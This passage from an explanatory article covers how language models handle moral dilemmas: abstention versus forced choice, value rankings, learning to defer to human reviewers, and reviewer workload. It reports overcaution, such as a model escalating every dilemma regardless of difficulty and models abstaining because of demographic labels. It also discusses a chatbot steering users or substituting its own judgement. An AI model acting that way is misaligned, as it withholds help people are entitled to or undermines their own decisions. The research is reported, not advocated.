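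The team then replaced the coin with four other wordings:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The first three are claims about the patients, so they are closer to neutral verdicts than to abstentions. Only the last is clearly an abstention, and a reasonable one, since a doctor would want to know far more than age, drinking and dependents. The models rarely chose any of them. The wording somewhat affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, but no version brought indecision close to the human level.

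If a model chooses to settle a dilemma with a coin flip, the developer should have ordinary code make the random choice, because some models strongly favor one answer even when told to answer at random. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* asked ten models whether a man or a woman was more likely to have written a toxic sentence, and told them to answer at random. Four still chose the man so often that the gap between the two answers exceeded 90 percentage points.

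### Training a model to hesitate like people

Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four smaller models on human choices. They had 40 decisions from each of 132 people, and used the first 30 for training and the last 10 for testing. Before training, none of the models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, and the best, Qwen3-14B, predicted 65.8% of the test decisions correctly, up from 45.2%.

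But the models' indecision usually didn't match the person's. Over 60% of it was on questions where the person had made a choice, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

Those figures are poor, though they may still be better than chance. Suppose people were undecided on 250 of 1,000 questions and the model on 150, with 60 in common. Then 60% of the model's undecided answers are wrong (90 of 150), and it misses 76% of the questions that left people undecided (190 of 250). If the model's 150 undecided answers had been spread at random, about 38 would have matched, so 60 matches would mean that it had learned something about which questions leave people undecided.

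The task also limited how well any model could do, because the prompt described the patients but not the person deciding, and two people can react differently to the same pair. A small neural network and a decision tree, both trained only on these choices, scored 66.6% and 64.4%, about the same as Qwen3-14B. That suggests much of the error came from differences between people that the data could not explain. A developer training a screener this way would do better to predict what share of people hesitate over an action than whether one unknown person will.

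### Are newer models more willing to hesitate?

The nine models in the main comparison date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the result may not describe current ones. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found almost the opposite. It gave six models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a set of questions about whom a self-driving car should spare, and let them escalate the decision instead of making it. They escalated 68% to 100% of the time, and an extra signal to help with the decision made little difference for most models.

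The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies. It rarely expressed indecision about the kidney but escalated at least 97.7% of the car dilemmas. The studies used different dilemmas and also offered different ways out. Escalating leaves the decision to somebody else, whereas flipping a coin settles by chance who gets the kidney, and a model trained to be careful may be much more likely to escalate. Nobody has yet tested this by offering both options on the same dilemmas.

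A high escalation rate doesn't prove good judgement either. Mistral Small 24B escalated every dilemma when it had no signal, so its escalations didn't distinguish close calls from dilemmas on which nearly everyone agrees.

### Finding hesitation under forced choice

A researcher can also look for hesitation by asking the same question many times, without offering a way out. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this with 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, using the MoralChoice survey. The survey contains 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who wants to die. Each scenario offers exactly two actions. The team asked every question in six forms (three phrasings, each with the actions in both orders) and collected five or ten answers to each form.

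They measured uncertainty with entropy. If a model chooses the first action with probability *p*, its entropy is

−*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 0 when the model always makes the same choice, 1 when it splits evenly and about 0.72 for an 80–20 split.

Averaging a model's answers across different forms of a question before calculating entropy can be misleading. A model that always picks whichever action comes first will choose each action half the time overall, which gives an entropy of 1, even though it gives the same answer every time to any one form of the question. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy for each form separately and averaged the results. That average is 0 for the model that always picks the first action and 1 for a model that splits evenly between the actions on every form.

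Most of the 28 models were uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios. The exceptions were mainly the large commercial models of the day, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, whose answers split about 80–20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to agree with each other, and all four strongly favored not helping the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had given these models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases, but did not test this.

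The survey had no way to record an abstention. Some models declined to answer a few scenarios, so the team added an instruction not to decline and discarded the invalid replies that remained. If a model gave no valid answer to a particular form of a question, they entered a probability of 0.5 for each action, so a model that refused to discuss assisted suicide would have looked equally likely to choose either action.

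These models are now of historical interest, but the method is still used. The MoralChoice prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) limits the model to "A" or "B" and forbids replies that start with "I cannot".

Somewhat newer models also seem too decisive when they have to choose. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how much of each respondent's judgement lay near an even split. The figure was 0.6 for people but at most 0.2 for the Claude 4.5 and GPT series. Two much older and smaller models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B, came close to the human figure, but the paper attributes this to randomness in their answers rather than to the difficulty of the scenarios.

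Decisiveness can also disappear when something irrelevant changes. When Dickerson and colleagues put the kidney questions in a different order, Gemini 2.0 Flash switched its preferred patient in 43% of the pairs. For all the models, such switches happened only where the patients had different numbers of dependents. Gemini seldom varied its answer while the order stayed the same, so a test with one fixed order would have missed the instability. In *ABHBench* (2026), by contrast, the order of the options had little effect on any model's choices, but o3-mini and Mistral Small 3.2 chose almost at random in some critical scenarios, which would have looked like firm decisions if each question had been asked only once.

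### What a neutral answer does to a model's values

Researchers often use forced choices to work out what a model values. Mahajan and colleagues tested whether 24 models act on the values they endorse in the abstract. Each model first compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Each task produced a ranking of the 16 values.

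The team compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*³ − *n*),

where *n* is the number of values. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value typically sits about six places apart in the two rankings. At 0.7, the typical difference is between three and four places.

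In some runs the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The team left those answers out of the rankings.

| Abstract values | Dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

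The improvement in the second row makes sense because neutral answers, which were common at this stage, removed many weak comparisons. Without a neutral option, a model that has no stable preference between, say, truthfulness and privacy must still pick one, and that pick adds noise to the ranking.

The correlation in the third row collapses because there is too little data. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model answers "Depends" to 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain, which is too few to rank 16 values. Some models were also neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, which left little data for either ranking. In these conditions, a correlation near zero is not evidence that a model acts against its values, and Mahajan and colleagues themselves call the measure unreliable.

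Putting each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas did not reliably narrow the gap, and it widened it for the Claude models. A developer can't assume that a screener will follow a list of priorities just because the list came from its own answers.

### Why the bias study looks different

*To Compare, or Not to Compare*, by contrast, reported that a neutral option rarely moved preferences by more than five percentage points. But in its detailed gender results, which cover ten models on five tests, 23 of the 50 figures moved by at least five points. Fifteen of those came from the two tests where models used the neutral option most.

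The study measured preference with the parity gap, the share of answers favouring one group minus the share favouring the other. When a neutral option was available, the study counted only the answers that picked a side. On a test about who should receive some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B favoured women by 77 points under forced choice. With the neutral option, the gap was 33 points, but the model declined to choose 92% of the time, so women led by less than 3 points across all answers.

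Both numbers are useful. The 33 measures the model's leaning when it picks a side, and the 3 measures how much that leaning would affect people if the system could actually decline.

In other cases the leaning grew. When asked who wrote a toxic sentence, GPT-OSS-120B declined to choose 48% of the time. When it did choose, it almost always picked men, which widened the gap from 85 points to nearly 100. Judged only by how often it declined, the model might have seemed cautious.

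The two studies are compatible. Mahajan and colleagues needed enough comparisons to build a ranking, so losing most of the answers made their measure unusable. A handful of answers can show the direction of a parity gap, which is all that measure requires. The options also meant different things. "Depends" is a sensible reply to the question of whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, while "Prefer not to answer" sounds more like a refusal. The bias questions also contained no fact that could have justified either choice.

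Other research on how answer formats affect measured values is just as mixed. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes three such studies. In one, forced answers became closer to random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, models showed stronger cultural leanings when they could answer freely. The third found broadly consistent results in both formats. Developers therefore probably can't use a fixed correction to convert results from one format to the other.

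### When the list is missing a better answer

Someone who dislikes both options may not be undecided. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two more options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept part of each original aim, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in somebody the dilemma had left out. For the office charity fund, a compromise might split the money between the birth-control campaign and another cause, while a reframed option might let each employee direct a share.

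People wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows how often respondents chose an added option.

| Who wrote the added options | People | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.2% | 82.0% |

About three in five times, people chose an option that a forced choice between the original two would have excluded. The models preferred GPT-5's options, perhaps because they favour a style like their own. The comparison can't prove that authorship made the difference, because the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas. But people chose both sets about equally often, which makes it less likely that GPT-5's options were simply better.

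Choi and colleagues also found that models agreed with people more often when people chose an added option (65% to 69%) than when people chose an original one (about 50%). Chance would explain most of this agreement. The models chose an added option about 60% of the time overall, so even if their choices were unrelated to people's, they would have agreed about 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. Their actual agreement was only about five to ten points higher in each case.

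An annotator who proposes a compromise has reached a verdict, so the answer shouldn't be recorded as an abstention. If the screener's annotators can choose only "acceptable", "wrong" or "can't tell", someone who thinks the donation would be fine if staff could opt out may tick "can't tell". The developer would then train the screener to abstain on a case that the annotator had judged acceptable on one condition. A blank line for other suggestions on the annotation form would prevent this.

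### Filling the gap with an assumption

Moral questions rarely come with an answer key that shows when to abstain, but questions about other people's preferences sometimes do. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions that could not be answered from a set of rankings. Suppose a colleague ranks four gifts from first to fourth. Her ranking doesn't show whether she would rather have the first and fourth or the second and third, so the right answer is that nobody can tell.

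All four models almost always chose the pair with the single best item. They did the same even when that item was on its own and the other bundle held 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption, and giving credit to answers that stated it barely changed the results.

Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" had mixed effects, much as it did on factual questions. On one task it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the preferences determined the answer.

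A similar shortcut may partly explain why the models showed so little indecision about kidneys. In a second experiment with eight patient profiles, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking habits or health. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People also cared about age, but might choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. If a model always decides by one attribute, two patients will rarely seem closely matched, so it will seldom have a reason to flip the coin.

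### Abstentions that depend on a label

Some models abstain because of particular words in a question. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should report a friend who bullies students. The prompt also described four people by gender and by race or religion. One version stated these facts directly ("woman, Hispanic"), while in the other the model had to work them out from a logic puzzle with clues such as "A and B have the same gender".

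The researchers then asked two kinds of question. Identity questions were about whether one of the four could be the person in the story, such as the bully. Decision questions were about what to do if that person were the bully. The study counted any reply that was not on the list of permitted answers as an abstention, and the table gives the share of these replies.

| Model | Question | Identity stated | Easy puzzle | Hard puzzle |
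|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Identity | 99.2% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Command R7B | Decision | 91.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decision | 17.0% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Decision | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

Gender and race have no bearing on who bullied the students, so abstaining from the identity question was justified in both versions. Gemma also solved the puzzles correctly about 98% of the time, so it had the same information in both. Yet it almost never abstained once the explicit labels were gone. Safety training had most likely taught it to refuse when a question put a demographic label next to an accusation, without teaching it why the question had no good answer. The puzzle also made the prompt longer and more formal, which may have contributed.

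This doesn't seem to be a general fault. The ten models not in the table gave off-list replies at most 0.4% of the time in every version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, and since the prompts offered no option to abstain, some of its 9.4% off-list replies may have been badly formatted answers. But for Gemma and Command R7B, a test that used only explicit labels would have given a completely wrong idea of how often they abstain.

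### When forcing an answer is useful

A forced choice can reveal a leaning that a neutral answer would hide, as it did with Llama 3.1 70B. It is also the right test for a system that will not be able to abstain in use. A donated kidney must go to someone while it is still usable, so a model that answers "Depends" in a test may still have to pick a patient once it is part of a hospital's software. If the screener's parser accepts only two words, the developer needs to know which one the model will give.

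Forced choice can also produce a leaning that hardly exists otherwise, as with GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* also asked about each candidate separately, for example whether a school should hire Mary, instead of asking for a choice between Mary and James. With separate questions, the parity gap for gender mostly stayed within about 10 points on three of the paper's five tests. The screener judges one action at a time, so a test that makes it choose between two people may exaggerate the bias in its ordinary verdicts. The leaning could still matter if somebody later used the same model to rank job applicants.

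For the screener, a developer can ask the same questions with and without an option to abstain and look at where the answers differ. Which format reveals the model's "real" values doesn't matter for this purpose.

### Testing the verdict, the abstention and the reason

Even a test with a good mix of formats can fail to detect that a verdict was right by accident. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and concluded that the field puts too much weight on whether verdicts match an answer key. They want more tests of the quality of the reasoning, and argue that reasonable people disagree too much about morality for most such keys to be definitive. Their case is strong for contested questions but goes too far for actions like billing a customer for an invented debt, where the developer can safely use a key.

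Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how well six leading models identified the relevant facts, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a judgement and noticed missing information. On standard short scenarios, the models generally did better than people with no special training. When the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. This matters for abstention because a model that overlooks the question of permission has no basis for asking about it.

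A test for the screener could combine these ideas:

1. Ask people first. Give them the same actions and the same options as the screener, plus the blank line for suggestions. Ask some of them again a few weeks later, because the screener can't be expected to match people better than they match themselves.
2. Run every action in three formats: the two verdicts only, the full list of options, and free text. Repeat each one about 20 times with the options in different orders.
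3. Write a second version of each action that keeps the morally relevant facts but changes the surface. "Turn down the Muslim applicant" might become "turn down the applicant who needs Friday afternoons free for prayers". Bury some of the facts in a longer message. The response should stay the same.
4. Check the reasons. An abstention should name the missing fact or describe the disagreement, and a reader who doesn't know the expected answer should judge whether it does.

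Here are some invented results from the first two steps, in percentages.

| Action | People: acceptable / wrong / can't tell | Screener, two verdicts: acceptable / wrong | Screener, full list: acceptable / wrong / abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a debt and bill a customer for it | 0 / 98 / 2 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Tell a nervous colleague that her poor presentation went well | 40 / 25 / 35 | 50 / 50 | 45 / 50 / 5 |
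| Give the charity fund to the birth-control campaign | 50 / 45 / 5 | 95 / 5 | 5 / 0 / 95 |
| Read an absent colleague's mailbox | 10 / 30 / 60 | 15 / 85 | 0 / 10 / 90 |

The screener handles the invented debt case well. In the presentation case, its answers split evenly when it is forced to choose, yet it almost never abstains when allowed to, so the verdict a user gets depends on chance. The developer could fix this by running the question several times and having the screener abstain whenever the answers differ.

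On the charity fund, the screener abstains as it should, but when forced to choose, it strongly favours approval. This does no harm while it can abstain. If a later change to the prompt or the parser removed that option, about 19 of 20 such requests would pass, so the developer should record this tendency and rerun the test after every change.

The mailbox result looks good, but the developer still has to read the reasons given for abstaining. An abstention is useful if the reason is that it is unclear whether the colleague agreed. If the reason is only that privacy is a sensitive subject, the abstention may be a reaction to the word "mailbox".

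The charity fund question also shows why a screener's abstention rate should not always match the share of people who can't tell. Only 5% of the people couldn't tell, because nearly everyone had a firm view, though those views conflicted. A screener trained to match that share would give a verdict 95% of the time. The developer should compare the screener's abstentions with the share of people who can't tell when a question is ambiguous, and with how evenly people's verdicts divide when it is contested.

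## What happens after an abstention, and whether it makes a system safer

When the screener abstains on a request to read an absent colleague's mailbox, the office assistant must still open the mailbox, leave it closed or ask a person. The software around the screener determines which it does, and so whether the reject option prevents any harm.

### Where the decision goes

The choice may come down to one line of code. If the assistant acts unless the verdict is "wrong", an abstention has the same effect as "acceptable", and the search that follows is no better for the colleague than one the screener approved. If the assistant acts only when the verdict is "acceptable", an abstention blocks the search just as "wrong" would. A programmer could write either line without realising that it decides every doubtful case, and the log would show "abstain" both ways.

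At a threshold of 0.8, the screener judged 700 of the 1,000 held-out actions, got 42 of those wrong, and abstained on the other 300. If it had to answer those 300, it would get 108 wrong. Suppose 120 of the 300 are harmful and 180 are harmless, and a reviewer would judge 90% of the 300 correctly.

| What happens to the 300 actions | Wrong outcomes among them | Wrong outcomes overall |
|---|---|---|
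| The screener has to give a verdict | 108 | 150 (15.0%) |
| All of them proceed | 120 | 162 (16.2%) |
| The assistant blocks all of them | 180 | 222 (22.2%) |
| A person decides | 30 | 72 (7.2%) |

Selective risk is 6% in each of the last three rows, because it ignores what happens after an abstention. Both automatic defaults produce more wrong outcomes than forced choice does, since they discard the weak evidence the screener had. The general formula is

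overall error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × error rate after an abstention.

If the reviewer decides the cases the screener abstains on, the overall error is 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 10% = 7.2%. The screener would have been wrong on 36% of those 300 actions, so abstaining lowers the overall error only if whatever handles them instead is wrong on less than 36%.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If passing a harmful action is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, 180 needless blocks do less damage than 20 harmful actions, and blocking may be the best automatic default. A needless block is also often easier to undo. The assistant can send a delayed refund the next day, but once someone has read a colleague's mail, that can't be reversed. For other actions, the block is the mistake that can't be undone, since someone could die if a warning about a faulty heater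 is delayed. A developer should therefore set the default separately for each kind of action, based on which mistake can still be corrected.

Sending a question to a person can also lead to an automatic default. If requests expire after 24 hours and the assistant then goes ahead, every request that nobody read counts as approved. If a customer's offer closes at five o'clock and the request is still in the queue at six, the delay has the same effect as a verdict of "wrong".

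Some abstentions don't need a reviewer. When the screener abstains because it lacks a fact, such as whether a colleague agreed, the assistant can ask the person who made the request, which takes a few seconds.

### Handing over when the person is likelier to be right

Chow's rule charges the same cost for every abstention, but a reviewer may be excellent on some questions and poor on others. Methods known as learning to defer replace that fixed cost with the chance that the reviewer will be wrong about the particular question. ("Deferral" here means passing the question to a named person or another system.)

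Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is:

defer if P(the person is right) ≥ P(the classifier's best verdict is right).

Two invented cases show how this differs from a threshold of 0.8.

| Action | Screener is right | Person is right | Threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
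| Approve an unusual expense claim | 0.70 | 0.60 | Abstain | Give a verdict |
| Read an absent colleague's mailbox | 0.85 | 0.97 | Give a verdict | Defer |

The threshold sends the expense claim to a reviewer who will judge it worse than the screener would. It leaves the mailbox request with the screener, although the reviewer could phone the colleague and ask. Mozannar and Sontag's proof allows for this advantage, since the expert can have information that the classifier never sees.

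A review also takes time, and the developer can subtract a penalty for it from the person's probability. With a penalty of 0.05, the mailbox comparison is 0.92 for the person against 0.85 for the screener, so the question still goes to the person. With a penalty of 0.15, it is 0.82 against 0.85, and the screener should answer. When the expected loss from consulting the person is the same for every question, the rule reduces to Chow's.

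The rule needs both probabilities for actions that nobody has labelled. Mozannar and Sontag train a single network to make the comparison by adding "defer" to its list of verdicts. Nobody has to label an example "defer". Each training example has the right verdict and a record of what the person decided, and the loss is

−ln(probability of the right verdict) − ln(probability of "defer"),

where the second term counts only if the person was right.

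Suppose the network gives "acceptable" 0.5, "wrong" 0.2 and "defer" 0.3, and the right verdict is "acceptable". If the person got it wrong, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and training raises only "acceptable". If the person got it right, the loss also includes −ln 0.3, which brings it to about 1.90, and training raises "defer" at the expense of "wrong". "Acceptable" stays at 0.5 because this loss is lowest when "acceptable" and "defer" are both 0.5.

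Now take a kind of action that is acceptable 70% of the time and that the person judges correctly 80% of the time. The average loss is

−0.7 ln(*a*) − 0.3 ln(*w*) − 0.8 ln(*d*),

where *a*, *w* and *d* are the network's outputs for "acceptable", "wrong" and "defer" and add up to 1. The loss is lowest when each output is proportional to the number in front of its logarithm. Those numbers add up to 1.8, so the outputs are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39, 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. "Defer" has the largest output because 0.8 is more than 0.7, so choosing the largest output applies the rule. This holds exactly only with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit them.

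Training both parts together also lets a small network concentrate on what the person can't do. In an example from the same paper, the data contain two groups, one of which the person already judges perfectly, and no single straight line separates the right answers in both. A simple classifier trained alone has to fit both groups at once and probably fails on both, while one trained with the option to defer can learn the second group well and leave the first to the person.

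Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out a drawback of that specialisation in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. The classifier will be worst on the questions it usually defers, so the system will do badly if the reviewers are away and the classifier has to answer them. Alves and colleagues instead train the classifier on everything and use a separate model to predict how likely each reviewer is to be right. That model needs only one reviewer's decision per example, which is what most offices would have on file.

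They also note that later researchers found the 2020 loss poor at estimating the person's accuracy. One possible reason is that the formula allows impossible values. Dividing the "defer" output by 1 minus itself should give the person's accuracy, and 0.44/0.56 does give about 0.8. But the network can also give "defer" an output of 0.6, which would imply that the person is right 150% of the time. Separate training seems better for a screener whose reviewers are sometimes away.

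### Choosing what the reviewer gets to see

A reviewer's accuracy depends partly on the information that comes with the question. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends learning to defer so that the system chooses an expert and a piece of extra information together, with a fee for each, before it sees the information.

For the mailbox request, suppose the extra information is a record of which colleagues have agreed to share their mail, and the fee for finding it is 0.05. The privacy officer's fee is 0.10 and the office manager's is 0.02, because the privacy officer's time is scarcer.

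| Reviewer | Extra information | Chance of error | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | None | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Office manager | Consent record | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Privacy officer | None | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Privacy officer | Consent record | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The privacy officer is the better choice unless the reviewer is given the record. The record makes up for most of the difference in expertise, so the office manager is then better. A router that picked the reviewer before the information would choose the privacy officer and incur a loss of 0.19 instead of 0.13.

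Montreuil and colleagues prove that one natural way to train such a system, which multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, can pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The first is better, since the system doesn't have to get the information. But one version of the product loss scores each expert as twice the square root of its two penalties multiplied together, and the lower score wins. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the first is rejected because of its penalty with extra information, which the system would never use with that expert.

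Their own method picks one fixed expert as a reference and estimates how often each option fails, separately for cases the reference gets right and cases it gets wrong. If an option fails on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.20. This helps because the reference's result is known for every training record, even where the developer did not pay for the extra information.

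On both datasets, the version trained with all the information had the lowest average loss at every fee. These results come from development data that the experiments also used to choose the reference, so they may make the method look slightly better than it is. Training also requires every expert's answer to every record, which is easy to get from computer programs but expensive to get from people. A company with a few human reviewers would therefore find the 2024 method easier to use.

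### When nobody is the acknowledged expert

On a contested question, the developer can't calculate either side of the deferral rule, because both probabilities depend on the right verdict and people disagree about what that is.

If the router is trained to treat the majority's verdict as the correct answer, the system can still decide a moral question after the screener abstains as intended, because it chooses who reviews the question. Suppose 55% of informed people approve of giving the charity fund to the birth-control campaign and 45% oppose it. A reviewer who approves every such donation would be scored as right 100% of the time, and one who opposes every such donation would be scored as never right. The router would learn to send these questions to the first reviewer, who would approve the donation.

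A reviewer may still know more than the screener about the facts, such as what the campaign does with its money or what the fund's rules allow, and those facts can settle some cases. When they don't, the reason to hand the question over is that the reviewer has the authority to decide and has to answer for the decision, rather than that the reviewer is more likely to be right.

That calls for a written rule instead of a learned one. The developer could send every contested question about the fund to the committee that runs it, along with the main arguments on each side. If individual reviewers have to decide, assigning them at random at least keeps the software from choosing a side.

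The developer should not add the committee's decision to the training data as the correct label. If they did, the screener would start giving a confident verdict on birth control because of who sat on the committee that year. The developer can instead store the decision as a precedent, with its date and the names of those who made it, and let the committee change its mind.

### How many reviewers it takes

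Suppose the screener receives 10,000 questions a day and abstains on 20% of them, sending 2,000 to human reviewers. If each reviewer can handle 200 a day, the company needs ten reviewers. With only five, the backlog grows by 1,000 questions a day and reaches 20,000 after four working weeks. If the reviewers take the oldest questions first, a new question then waits 20 working days.

Even ten reviewers are barely enough, because a team working at full capacity can't catch up after falling behind. If one reviewer is out sick for a day, 200 questions are added to the queue and stay there until the volume falls or somebody works overtime. An eleventh reviewer would clear them in a day.

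A reviewer who handles 200 questions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If five reviewers try to keep up with all 2,000, each has 72 seconds per question. That may be enough to check a refund, but it is hardly enough to find out whether a colleague agreed to have her mail read. Reviewers under that pressure may start approving whatever looks familiar, and the company is then proceeding by default, even though a reviewer has signed off.

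The effect on the screener's thresholds can be large. With the costs used earlier (10 for passing a harmful action, 1 for blocking a harmless one and 0.5 for a review), and a reviewer who misses one harmful action in ten, abstaining is worthwhile when the chance of harm is between about 5.6% and 25%. If hurry raises the misses to one in four, the range shrinks to between 6.7% and 14.3%. If the reviewer misses 45% of harmful actions, the range disappears, and the screener would do just as well to decide everything itself.

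A developer can measure how reliably reviewers catch harmful actions by adding actions with known answers to the review queue, such as billing a customer for an invented debt. If reviewers catch 95% of the harmful ones in the morning and 70% late in the afternoon, the afternoon queue is too long. The check works best if these actions look like ordinary requests, and the reviewers should know that the company uses them.

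The developer can also reduce the reviewers' load by having the screener answer more questions. Cutting abstentions from 20% to 10% would leave 1,000 questions a day for review, which five reviewers can handle. If the screener would get 30% of the extra 1,000 questions wrong and an unhurried reviewer would get 10% wrong, this adds about 200 wrong outcomes a day. That is a lot of errors, but they may do less harm than a month's delay or a team that has stopped reading.

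Sending each question to the best reviewer for it does not always give the best result when reviewers' time is limited, for example when two reviewers have time for only one question each.

| Question | Personnel manager is right | Office manager is right |
|---|---|---|
| Read an absent colleague's mailbox | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Tell a team about a colleague's illness | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If the mailbox question goes to the personnel manager, who is slightly better at it, the illness question goes to the office manager, and the expected number of right answers is 0.95 + 0.60, or 1.55. Swapping the questions raises it to 0.90 + 0.90, or 1.80. Alves and colleagues' method looks for the best assignment of a whole batch, within a limit on each reviewer's workload. The limits can change daily without retraining, which suits a team with holidays and part-time staff.

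They tested it on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, whose errors depended on the features of each case, and it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Because the analysts were simulated, the result shows the value of better assignments but not how fatigue affects real reviewers.

### When somebody asks a chatbot for a judgement

A person who asks a chatbot whether something is wrong will usually make the decision themselves, so if the chatbot abstains, they are left to answer the question. The concern here is more about how the chatbot's answer affects the person's judgement than about what the software does next.

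If an employee on the charity committee asks whether the fund should support the birth-control campaign, the chatbot could give a verdict, set out the main positions or abstain.

| Response | What the employee gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A clear position to accept or argue with | The employee adopts it because of where it came from |
| Survey of positions | Reasons that the employee may not have considered | The selection or order favours one side, or a settled question looks open |
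| Abstention | An honest statement that there is no agreed answer | The employee is no better able to decide than before |

A friend's verdict might sway the employee just as much, but friends disagree with each other. Suppose 100,000 people ask about the same issue, and a verdict changes the minds of 4,000 of them. If they asked friends who split 55 to 45, most of the changes would cancel out and leave a net shift of about 400 people. If they all asked one chatbot that always gave the same verdict, all 4,000 would move in the same direction. So even a small effect on each person could matter for public debate.

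A developer can measure how abstaining affects users' views by randomly assigning users to different responses and asking for their view before and after, on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 100 (acceptable).

| Response | Average change in view |
|---|---|
| None | +1 |
| "This is acceptable" | +9 |
| "This is wrong" | −7 |
| Survey of positions, supporters first | +3 |
| Survey of positions, opponents first | 0 |
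| Abstention | +1 |

The 16-point gap between the opposite verdicts best measures how much the verdict matters, because the two responses are otherwise alike. The same comparison for the survey shows that the order of the arguments shifts views by 3 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the developer needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the change lasts.

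The employee may have changed their view because they learned something, so the developer could also test each verdict with and without reasons. If a bare verdict moves people as far as one with good arguments, they are probably deferring to the chatbot instead of weighing what it wrote. As a further check, the developer could ask people to state the best argument against their own view. They should do this better after reading a survey than after a verdict or an abstention.

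### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The two companies' published guidance mostly favours the survey. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as guidance organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

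*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance that a model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, for example before they send an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that does so undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment".

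In the version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) was more specific about contested questions. It told the model never to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and listed leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics among its examples of steering. By that standard, a bare abstention on the birth-control campaign could itself count as steering.

The worked examples in that version illustrate the same point. When a user asks whether to leave a partner, the recommended reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and then asks when things started to change. OpenAI marks "Honestly? Yes" as a violation. In another example, a voter who favours one candidate asks the model to change his mind. The recommended reply gives him information and general arguments for the other side. OpenAI rejects both "I can't help with that" and the claim that his candidate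 would be terrible for AI policy, a subject he had said interested him.

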